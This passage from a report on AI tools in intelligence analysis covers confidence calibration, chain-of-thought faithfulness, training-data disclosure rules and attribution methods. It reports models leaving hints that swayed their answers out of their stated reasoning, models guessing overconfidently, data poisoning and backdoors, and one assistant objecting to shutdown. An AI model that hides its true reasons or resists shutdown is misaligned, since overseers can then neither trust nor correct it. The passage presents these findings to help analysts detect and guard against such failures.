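| Corrected | 70% | 20% | 0 | 0.185 |
| Same for every event | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0.248 |

#### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions required arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and some asked for an exact word from a well-known book. Others, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, were almost impossible to answer without having been there.

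Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Nearly all the probabilities it gave were either close to 25% or above 80%. Within each generation, larger models did better than smaller ones.

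A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about as well as the best models. One person's score is weak evidence of how models compare with people in general.

Other research suggests caution about the confidence figures that models state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence can also change with the wording of the request, though larger models are steadier. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more consistent models, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that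 more careful prompting does not reliably fix the problem.

#### Asking repeatedly

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the system answers eight times out of ten that the icebreaker will be ready by 31 January, the agreement is 80%. Free-text replies rarely match word for word, so some versions group them by meaning, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes.

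The two methods can work together. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the most common answer from several replies and averaged the confidence figures the model had given with that answer. The calibration error was still about 18 points, and about 31 points on tasks unlike those in the training data. Extra training in calibration reduced these errors to about 10 and 18 points.

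Agreement measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. If the port never published notices about overrunning repairs, all ten replies would draw on the same incomplete record and contain the same mistake. Ten replies from one model are a little like Curveball's hundred reports, because they look like a lot of evidence but have one origin. An analyst could fairly report that a model's answer kept changing. Reporting that it stayed the same would be less informative and could mislead a reader who took it for corroboration.

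#### Asking for words

ICD 203 requires words such as "likely", so it matters what probabilities a model uses them to express. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compares models with a table of human meanings compiled from earlier studies and reports that models express uncertainty differently from people. In that table, "very likely" averages about 85%, which is within the directive's band of 80–95%, so a model that uses the phrase differently from most people is also likely to depart from the directive.

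Models also have to interpret words such as "likely" when they summarise other people's reports. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which models gave these words probabilities broadly similar to the ones people give, but the probabilities shifted with the model's own beliefs about the statement. Suppose a clerk says that a landing on Skerry Island is "likely", but the model's training makes a landing seem far-fetched. The model might then read "likely" as a lower probability than the clerk meant. Its summary would mix the clerk's view with its own, and the endnotes would not reveal this.

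An agency can avoid part of this problem by asking the model for a probability and having ordinary software choose the matching term from ICD 203's scale. The probability may still be wrong, but "likely" will mean the same thing in every report. When the model summarises a source, it should quote the source's own term.

#### When nobody asks

All these tests prompt the model for a probability or for uncertain language. People often don't do this in everyday use, and the answers can sound much more certain than they should. The assistants in EBU's study declined to answer only 0.5% of questions. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini would fill a gap with explanation when the right answer was "we don't know". EBU's study cites researchers at OpenAI, who think training and testing reward models for guessing, much as an exam does if it gives no credit for a blank answer.

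A model can therefore give well-calibrated probabilities when asked and still write a misleading report, if those probabilities never affect what it writes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* makes this point about errors in general. In the Norland example, a model might, when asked, give the icebreaker a 55% chance of being ready, but state in its draft report that the fleet "will be able to leave Varn".

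### Does the written reasoning name what changed the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not necessarily provide the statement of assumptions and evidence that ICD 203's third standard requires.

Researchers can test whether a model reports its reasoning accurately by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint, such as a note that an expert prefers option B. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) counts the model as influenced if it changes its answer to the one in the hint. ("Chain of thought" means the model's written reasoning.) The hint is the likely cause because nothing else changed. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

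*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced, all from models whose parameters are public.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the final answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A customer who read only the final answers would have learned about the hint in a third of cases, while a reviewer who also read the reasoning would have seen it mentioned in almost nine out of ten. This is a strong argument for agencies to keep the full reasoning with their own copy of a report and to avoid systems that discard it.

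The "nine out of ten" figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted disclosures by searching for keywords. Reasoning that mentioned the hint but claimed to ignore it could count as disclosure, even though the hint had changed the answer.

The choice of measure can considerably change how faithful a model's reasoning appears. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated method classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another classified 82.6%. Their results differed most for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. The models also disclosed hints less often when the hints applied social pressure than when they involved breaking rules.

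This finding should especially worry intelligence agencies. Suppose an officer's prompt includes the fact that the admiral expects Norland to invade, and the model's estimate rises from 40% to 60%. The draft might attribute the increase to the fuel barges without mentioning the admiral. Every sentence could be true and properly cited, but the report would still break the rule that analysis must be independent of political pressure, and the analyst might not notice.

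Hint experiments are also limited to testing influences that researchers insert, one at a time. They don't show what else shaped an ordinary answer, including anything the model learned in training.

### How has the Belfer Center's analysis held up?

In a 2024 paper for the Belfer Center, McMahon listed what an AI tool would need to do to meet ICD 203's third and fourth standards. McMahon chose these two because a simple tool and a sample set of documents would be enough to test them. The paper recommended this test but reported no results. Other studies have since produced evidence on most of McMahon's criteria, though none was designed to test ICD 203.

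| What the tool should do | Evidence since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cite documents that let the analyst verify a finding | Onweller and colleagues found that leading models cite routinely, but the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time |
| Mark wording taken directly from a source | EBU's journalists found altered and invented quotations |
| Report facts without characterising them | In EBU's study, Perplexity credited a German broadcaster with calling Viktor Orbán's rule "authoritarian and illiberal", which the cited page did not |
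| Stay consistent | Full Fact found a handful of clear failures |
| Offer plausible alternatives | *DeepTRACE* found that AI search and research tools often gave one-sided answers to debate questions |

McMahon asked whether a tool could follow the required format at all, and leading commercial models now mostly can. In Onweller and colleagues' test, these models produced a usable report with citations for 83–100% of the questions, compared with 17–40% for three open models. Current commercial models can usually follow instructions like McMahon's sample prompt, which tells the tool to separate the documents' contents from its own assumptions and judgments.

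Quotations have also become easier to check. Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic service that links a citation to the exact characters in the source document. Software can then confirm a quotation without relying on the model, although someone still has to decide whether the quotation supports the argument.

The content can still be wrong. A Georgian broadcaster in the EBU's study asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The assistant found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not done so. It presented a gap in the information as a fact, which is the error that the third standard is meant to prevent. Dividing the answer into "information", "assumptions" and "judgments" would not have caught it.

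McMahon kept the proposed test simple by leaving out some harder requirements, such as explaining what happens to a judgment if an assumption is wrong and identifying which indicators would change the assessment. A new test should include these requirements because they give the customer something to act on.

The paper's most durable requirement comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. NIST's principles for explainable AI require explanations to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The hint experiments show that a tool could meet every requirement in the table above and still fail this one.

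### Are human analysts any better?

A common reply is that people misreport their reasons too, and psychologists have found that people can give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own choices. The analysts who decided that the wall in Curveball's case was a temporary deception probably believed it, and may not have realised how much they wanted his story to be true.

This is a good argument against banning AI drafts for their imperfect explanations, but a weaker one for accepting those explanations. Analysts have different blind spots, so a colleague may catch an error, while a model that every agency uses could repeat the same error in all of them. Reviewers can also question an analyst over several days and remember how the analyst's earlier explanations turned out.

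Reviewers can test a model in one way they can't test an analyst, by rerunning the same question with a single change, such as removing a document. An analyst who has read the document can't forget it and reconsider the evidence without it. For the judgment about the icebreaker, a reviewer could try four checks that don't depend on the model's own account.

- **Open the sources.** Someone other than the author confirms that each port notice contains the claim beside it. A second model can help, but it may have biases of its own, so a person should check the claims that matter most.
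- **Take a source away.** If the estimate stays the same without the port notices, they probably had little effect on it, or other documents contain the same information.
- **Remove the opinions from the prompt.** If the estimate falls when the admiral's view is gone, the analyst knows to discount the first draft.
- **Keep score.** The agency records the model's probabilities and compares them with events.

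The second and third checks need several runs each, because a model's answer can vary even when nothing has changed. They would be excessive for a routine summary but worth the effort for a judgment that might send ships to Skerry Island.

Checking the model's stated confidence against outcomes takes longer. If a perfectly calibrated model gave each of ten independent events a 90% chance, seven or fewer would still happen about 7% of the time, so the agency would need far more than ten forecasts to tell overconfidence from bad luck. It would also have to start a new record whenever the supplier replaced the model.

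## What should be disclosed about the data a model was trained on?

The training data is the closest thing to a source for a model's claim that no retrieved document supports, such as the remark that the port of Varn usually freezes in winter. ICD 206 lists factors that make a source more or less credible, and most of them also apply to a training set. The reader mainly needs to know how much of the subject the data covers, when the data ends, how the developer selected it, and whether anyone could have planted false material in it.

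Few developers publish that much. The European Union and California now require public summaries of training data, but the early summaries were scarce or vague. Better records would help, but they could not prove a training set harmless, because nobody can read all of it and false material may look just like the rest.

### What makes a training set credible?

A training set's coverage corresponds to a human source's access. The size of the set is a poor guide to its coverage. A model may have learned from millions of pages about shipping and three about Varn, and it will write about both with the same fluency. Crawlers, the programs developers use to collect web pages, can also over-represent older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions, as Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. They could easily miss notices in Norlandic from a small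 harbour office.

For a model, the equivalent of a source's age is the cut-off date, after which the developer collected no more training data. Norland's icebreaker entered dry dock in October, so a model whose data ends in June can't have learned this in training. Anything it writes about the ship without retrieval describes an earlier situation. A recent cut-off date also doesn't guarantee that the data is recent. A page collected in June may date from 2009, and the data usually contains little about the final months before the cut-off, because people go on writing about an event for years.

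Bias enters when developers choose what to keep. They remove duplicates, spam and material they consider harmful, and they give extra weight to text they consider good. A filter against violent content might remove a lot of war reporting, which would suit a homework assistant but not one for military analysts. The *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* acknowledges that U.S. intelligence agencies also select data deliberately, to focus on foreign targets and to limit the use of information about Americans. Those are good reasons, but a model trained mostly on reports of hostile fleets may too readily classify any fleet taking on fuel as hostile.

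Fine-tuning adds the preferences of the people who write or rate example answers, so their expertise matters. Raters who know nothing about sea ice may prefer whichever answer sounds more confident.

Deception here means planting false training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Anyone can do this by putting a page on the web and waiting for a crawler to collect it, without having to lie to someone as an informant does. Norland's government could publish hundreds of false port notices with short repair times, and a model trained on them might underestimate how long the icebreaker will stay in dock.

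The comparison with a human source has a limit. Curveball's reports concerned one weapons program, so one descriptor could have covered them. A developer writes a single description of a training set for every question that anyone might ask the model, and the analyst has to work out what it means for the question at hand. For the remark about ice, the result might be:

> We found no document that supports this statement. The statement probably reflects the model's training data. The developer collected that data up to June and has not disclosed how much of it is in Norlandic.

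A customer who reads this knows to treat the remark as background. But the analyst needs a record of the data to write even these two sentences.

### How do developers document their data?

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, has a related format called a dataset card.

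A datasheet is the tool closest to a source descriptor, but developers often write it after the work is over. Orr argues that such documents turn a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story, so readers can't see where the developers might have chosen differently. A language model may also be trained on hundreds of datasets. An analyst could read an accurate datasheet for each and still not know how much each contributed to the mixture.

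Model cards, which date from 2019, describe the finished model. According to *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), a guide from the anonymous blog The AI Downside, a card summarises a model's intended uses, test results and known limits, and every major lab now publishes them. Longer versions, called system cards, can describe safety testing in detail. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts. But the developer decides what goes into a card, and the training data is usually left out. An analyst following ICS 206-01 could take performance figures from a model card but would often have to look elsewhere for the origin of the training data.

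Smaller developers often publish no model card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study in which only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had one.

A machine-readable provenance record puts facts like those in datasheets and model cards, which are written for people, into fixed fields that software can search and compare. PROV, a standard for such records since 2013, links things (such as a file) to activities (such as translating it) and to the people, organisations or software responsible. For a collection of port notices, the record might show that a crawler copied them on 3 May, a program translated them into English on 10 May, and a filter then removed 400 of them. The record can also include a digital fingerprint of each version, which changes if anyone alters the file.

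Croissant, the best-known recent format, is more modest and describes a dataset's files, fields, creator and licence. Hugging Face and other dataset libraries support it. The format makes public datasets easier to identify, but developers rarely release an equivalent record of the private data used to train a commercial model.

A provenance record cannot establish that its first entry is true. If Norland's harbour office lied in a notice, the record would accurately trace the lie through every later step.

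### What must US intelligence agencies record?

ODNI's ICD 505 instructs the intelligence community's chief data officer to set minimum standards for documenting the data used to train AI. They apply to AI that agencies buy as well as AI they build. At the least, the standards must cover three kinds of data:

- imputed data, in which someone has filled gaps with estimates;
- augmented data, which usually means altered copies of real examples;
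- synthetic data, which is artificially generated.

It makes sense to single out these groups because, for example, a synthetic port notice may look exactly like a real one even though no ship ever docked. But the ordinary web pages that make up much of a language model's training data belong to none of these groups, so minimal standards could leave them largely undocumented.

The directive also requires agencies to track the provenance of their AI throughout its life. To support this, the intelligence community's chief AI officer must designate a model registry, a central inventory in which agencies document each of their models. Staff across the community must be able to find and open the entries, except those exempt for security reasons.

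A registry could greatly improve citations. ICD 206 already requires an unambiguous identifier for each source, and a registry number would lead a reviewer to the exact model. However, the directive that calls for the registry lets the chief AI officer decide what an entry contains, so an entry may not describe the training data. The directive also gives access to the intelligence community but not to its customers, so a member of Congress who reads the report may have no way to look up the number.

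The U.S. Intelligence Community's ethics framework has more useful questions for an analyst than the directive does. They cover how complete the data is, whether it represents the field in which the agency will use the model, what kinds of bias it contains, and how the agency will tell users of the output about that bias. But the framework is, by its own description, a guide and "not a checklist", so a team could leave a question unanswered without breaking a rule.

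### What do Europe and California require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI for public use to post documentation of their training data on their websites. This documentation must include the 12 items listed in the law's text, which is in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024).

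| | ICD 505 | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the record | Intelligence staff | Anyone | Anyone |
| Web sources | Left to later standards | The top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, or fewer for small firms | "Sources or owners of the datasets" |
| Dates | Left to later standards | Latest month of collection, and the period of web crawling | Period of collection and date of first use |
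| Selection and filtering | Left to later standards | Copyright opt-outs and removal of illegal content | Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose |
| Synthetic data | Documentation standards required | Models that generated it | Whether the developer used it |
| Penalty | None stated | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

For an analyst, the most useful part of the EU template is the list of domains. If the list includes the website of Norland's harbour authority, the model was trained on at least part of that site. The model may still have been trained on the site if it isn't listed, because most developers can leave out 90% of the domains.

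Other parts are too coarse to help much. A developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so one training set in it can be 10,000 times the size of another. Developers need not disclose the proportions in which they mixed their data. For data licensed commercially from rights holders, they need only disclose that they have it and whether it is text, images, audio or video.

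AB 2013 comes closer to addressing Orr's concern that a list of contents doesn't explain why the developer chose them. The California law requires developers to describe how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or changed the data. In principle, these descriptions would reveal the filter that removed war reporting, but the law requires only a "high-level summary". Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that it doesn't define "high-level".

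AB 2013 also exempts systems developed for national security and available only to a federal entity, such as a model built solely for the CIA. But if the supplier adapted that model from a public chatbot, the chatbot would still need a summary of its training data, which an analyst could read.

#### Where the two laws stand

In Europe, new models have needed a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models by then.

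That count predates enforcement, so compliance may have improved. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Three weeks after that date, the office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

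AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and remains in force, although xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging it. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI, and the company appealed. At oral argument on 18 November, one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

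California's law on disclosing generative AI training data contains no penalty of its own. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) discusses the state's Unfair Competition Law as a possible means of enforcement.

OpenAI's disclosure under AB 2013 shows how little a company may publish. It groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also states that the company began collecting data around 2018. An analyst could not use the disclosure to compare two OpenAI models or judge how well either one covers Norland.

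### How much do developers disclose?

The most systematic measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have compiled since 2023. (Foundation models include language models.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern data, including its main sources, size, mix of languages and processing methods.

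The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, since the researchers added companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), tightened several indicators. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the amount of computation behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

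IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, since industry-wide pressures would have produced more similar scores. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses consistently scored higher than those that sell to consumers. This is encouraging for intelligence agencies, which are also large institutional customers.

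A model that anyone can download may still be poorly documented. Three influential developers of such models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. An agency can run one of their models on its own computers and inspect every parameter without learning what the developer trained it on.

One of the gaps also undermines the performance figures that ICS 206-01 calls for. No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. If the training data included the test questions and answers, the model's score partly measures memorization. A 95% accuracy figure in an endnote could then be correct but a poor guide to how the model will do on a new question about Varn.

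### Why do developers withhold the rest?

The main reason developers give for withholding details about their training data is competition. In its court filings, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. It also argues that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and taking its property by forcing it to disclose trade secrets. California replies that the required summaries are factual statements about a product, that they help people judge where a system's biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

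Copyright is probably as important. Orr argues that lawsuits have given developers a reason to keep quiet about their data. This is easy to believe, because a detailed public list of sources could be used as evidence in later lawsuits, and the sums involved are large. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.

The competition argument is reasonable for the exact recipe of a training set, which may have taken years of expensive experiments to develop. It is weak for the facts an analyst needs most, because a rival would gain very little from learning that a model's data ends in June or that 0.01% of it is in Norlandic.

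Agencies, unlike the public, can also require a supplier to hand over full records in confidence as a condition of the contract, and then put a short descriptor in the report. ICD 206 already works this way for human sources, whose details stay inside the government. Confidentiality would address most of the concern about rivals, though a supplier that feared a lawsuit might still prefer not to write everything down.

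### Would good records be enough?

A person reading 300 words a minute without a break would need almost 50,000 years to read a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Reading a sample would probably miss pages planted by a careful opponent. If one page in a million is planted, a random sample of 10,000 pages has only a 1% chance of including one. Developers therefore screen the data with software, which also has weaknesses.

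A screen for harmful content removes only the kinds of material it is built to detect. It would probably not remove Norland's false port notices, because they would contain no violence, abuse or instructions for making weapons.

Accurate documentation would not reveal the problem either. A datasheet could describe the material as "port notices, screened for harmful content", and a reviewer who opened the file would find port notices. Only someone who compared them with independent evidence, such as satellite images of the dock, would notice that the repair times were wrong.

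Checking datasets one at a time also misses how the developer combined them. A hundred false notices might do little harm among 10,000 genuine ones, but they could do much more if the developer filtered out most of the genuine notices or repeated the false ones many times during training.

Records should therefore state which datasets a developer used together, in what proportions, and at which stage of training. The EU template does not require the proportions, and neither AB 2013 nor ICD 505 expressly mentions them.

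Agencies also need to test the finished model, but ordinary tests could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as when the prompt contains a particular phrase. A descriptor should therefore report which checks were done and avoid calling the data "clean" or "safe". It is more accurate to write, "The agency screened its fine-tuning data for harmful content but has no access to the developer's original training data", so that readers know which part of the model nobody in government has examined.

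Good records are probably most valuable after someone discovers a problem. Before the Iraq war, analysts kept using a known fabricator's report because nobody had attached the fabrication warning to it. A poisoned dataset could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because it may have been used to train several models, each of which may have contributed to hundreds of reports. If the registry linked datasets to models, and endnotes linked models to reports, an agency could find every affected judgment and warn the customers who had read it.

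## Can an answer be traced to the training data that shaped it?

Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples affected a particular output. If these methods were good enough, an analyst could treat a model's output that the port of Varn usually freezes in winter much like a claim from an informant, and tell the reader where it came from.

Methods for tracing an answer to training data are not yet good enough for the models that analysts are likely to use. Software can search trillions of words of training text in seconds, but a search doesn't measure how much the text it finds influenced the answer. Researchers can sometimes predict almost perfectly how a small model would change if they removed some of its training data, but mostly for fine-tuning or short stretches of training.

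### What does influence mean?

The influence of a training example on an output is how much the output would have changed if the developer had left that example out and trained the model the same way otherwise. For a language model, the output is usually the probability of a piece of text. Suppose a model gives "usually freezes" a 60% chance of following "In winter, the port of Varn", but would have given it 45% without a certain harbour report in its training data. The report's influence is 15 percentage points.

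The obvious way to measure the report's influence on an answer is to retrain the model without the report. Training a leading model already cost millions of dollars in 2023, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). Ranking every document by its influence would take a separate run for each one, and the OLMo model described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) learned from 3.2 billion documents. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Researchers would need several runs with the report and several without it to be sure the report made the difference.

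### The influence function

Statisticians have used the influence function since the 1970s. It uses calculus to estimate, without retraining the model, how leaving out a training example would change it.

The gradient is the slope of the model's error, or loss, with one number for each parameter giving how the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly. The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss, which is how the gradient changes as the parameters move. If the loss is pictured as a valley, the same push moves its lowest point much farther when the valley is shallow than when it is steep-sided.

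The derivation has four steps.

1. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. At that point the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Give one example a small extra weight, ε. If the gradient of that example's loss is g, this adds a push of εg, and the old parameters are no longer at the lowest point.
3. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient of the average loss from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian.
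4. At the new lowest point the two cancel out, so HΔ + εg ≈ 0. This gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g, where H⁻¹ is the matrix equivalent of dividing by H.

Each of the N examples has a weight of 1/N in the average, so leaving one out means setting ε to −1/N. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the output then gives the estimated change in the output.

#### A worked example

Suppose three of the icebreaker's past repairs took 2, 4 and 9 weeks, and a simple model has one parameter, its estimate of a typical repair's length. If the loss for each repair is half the squared difference between the estimate and the true length, the estimate that minimizes the total loss is the mean, 5 weeks.

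The gradient for each repair is the estimate minus the true length, so for the 9-week repair it is 5 − 9 = −4. The Hessian is 1, because raising the estimate by one week raises each gradient by one. Leaving out the 9-week repair means setting ε to −1/3, so the predicted change is −(−1/3) × (−4) ÷ 1, or about −1.33 weeks. The true change is −2 weeks, because the estimate falls from 5 to 3, the mean of 2 and 4.

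The gap arises because the formula uses the curvature calculated from all three repairs. Removing the 9-week repair reduces the curvature, or Hessian, by a third, to 2/3. Dividing 1.33 by 2/3 gives the correct answer of 2.

This error shrinks quickly as the data grows. When a model fits a mean to N examples, the true change from removing one example is N/(N − 1) times the predicted change, so with 1,000 examples the prediction is only 0.1% too small. Removing a large share of the data at once makes the error large again.

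The formula has more serious problems with neural networks. Its derivation assumes that the model is at the bottom of a single valley in the loss, but a neural network's loss has many valleys, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the bottom of any of them. For a language model, the formula is therefore only a rough guide to what retraining would do.

### Estimating influence in a language model

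Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian because the full matrix would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries, far too many to compute or store.

1. They ignored interactions between the model's layers and described each layer with much smaller matrices. They had to do this only once per model.
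2. For each answer, they computed the gradient of its log-probability and combined it with the approximate inverse Hessian.
3. They multiplied the result by the gradient of each candidate training passage. A high positive score meant that the passage had probably made the answer more likely.

The third step requires the most computation, since computing gradients for the whole training set would take about as much as training the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first scored only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer, so it could miss passages related only in meaning. The second scanned a sample of at least 10 million passages and spread the computation across dozens of questions.

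In one answer, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top training passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. If larger models learn from themes as well as wording, a search for similar wording will miss much of what shaped their answers.

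#### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, took a different route to a similar formula.

1. Approximate the model with a linear one near its final parameters, so that each training example is represented by its gradient.
2. Compress each gradient with a random projection, which shrinks millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are.
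3. Score the examples with a standard formula for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.
4. Repeat this for several models, each with a random part of the training data, and average the results.
5. Reduce all the scores slightly and set the smallest to zero, because they are mostly noise.

The shortcuts reduce accuracy. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that the first step introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. If the second step compresses the gradients too far, even that separation can become unreliable.

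#### Searching a whole training set

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) extended gradient methods to all 365 million passages used to train a model with eight billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, stores a compressed gradient for every passage and compares it with the gradient of each new answer. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, which a large agency could manage, but the model was small by commercial standards.

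### Matching the text

OLMoTrace searches the training data for parts of an answer, without using gradients. It covers OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data.

1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the least common words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
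4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the prompt and the whole answer.

An index sorted like a dictionary makes the search fast. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens of training data took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace highlighted the words and led the user to web pages that contained them. If the remark about Varn's ice led to a harbour report in the same way, an analyst could read the report, judge its quality and cite it under ICD 206.

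### Why isn't a matching passage proof of influence?

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of an answer, or even as supporting evidence for it. A document can contain the same words while making a different point. The model might also have written the same sentence without that document, perhaps because thousands of other pages contained the same information.

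Park and colleagues tested the difference between matching and influence. They fine-tuned a small language model on short texts, chose 50 questions it could then answer, and retrained it after removing different sets of texts.

| Texts removed before retraining | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Closest to the questions in wording | 10% |
| Labelled as stating the facts | 12% |
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |

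Removing the texts that stated the facts reduced the model's performance surprisingly little. Errors in the labels may explain part of this, but a model can also combine facts from several texts or learn from a pattern. For example, a text saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian might help it learn that a person from Korea is Korean.

Chang and colleagues found a similar gap in their larger model. They gave the finished model one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages found by TrackStar raised that probability by an average of 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for passages found by an ordinary word search. But the word search was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

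In one example from Chang and colleagues, the model correctly answered that an obscure man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the passage with the highest TrackStar score was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. They suggest that in such cases the answer may be a guess based on associations between names and nationalities. An analyst would have to call that a judgment based on an assumption, although the model's answer looks like a plain fact.

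Small changes in wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short extracts, but on those longer than 15 tokens it fell far behind a rival method because each new name interrupted the match. Translating or paraphrasing a port notice would probably interrupt matches in the same way.

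An analyst checking whether Varn freezes needs a text match, such as a page containing that fact, while an analyst checking whether false notices planted by Norland's government affected the model needs evidence of influence. Chang and colleagues found, though, that the two kinds of evidence overlapped more as their models grew and trained for longer.

### How well do the estimates predict retraining?

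Researchers usually validate an attribution method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrain the model without various random subsets of its training data and compare the changes in its output with the changes the method predicted. The score is a rank correlation, so 1 means the method put the changes in the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The score depends only on the order, so a method can get the sizes wrong and still score 1, as the example of the three repairs shows.

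| Repair removed | True change in the mean | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +1.5 | +1.00 |
| 4 weeks | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 9 weeks | −2.0 | −1.33 |

Every prediction is a third too small, but all are in the correct order. A report based on such a method could identify which repair mattered most, but should not quote the size of the effect.

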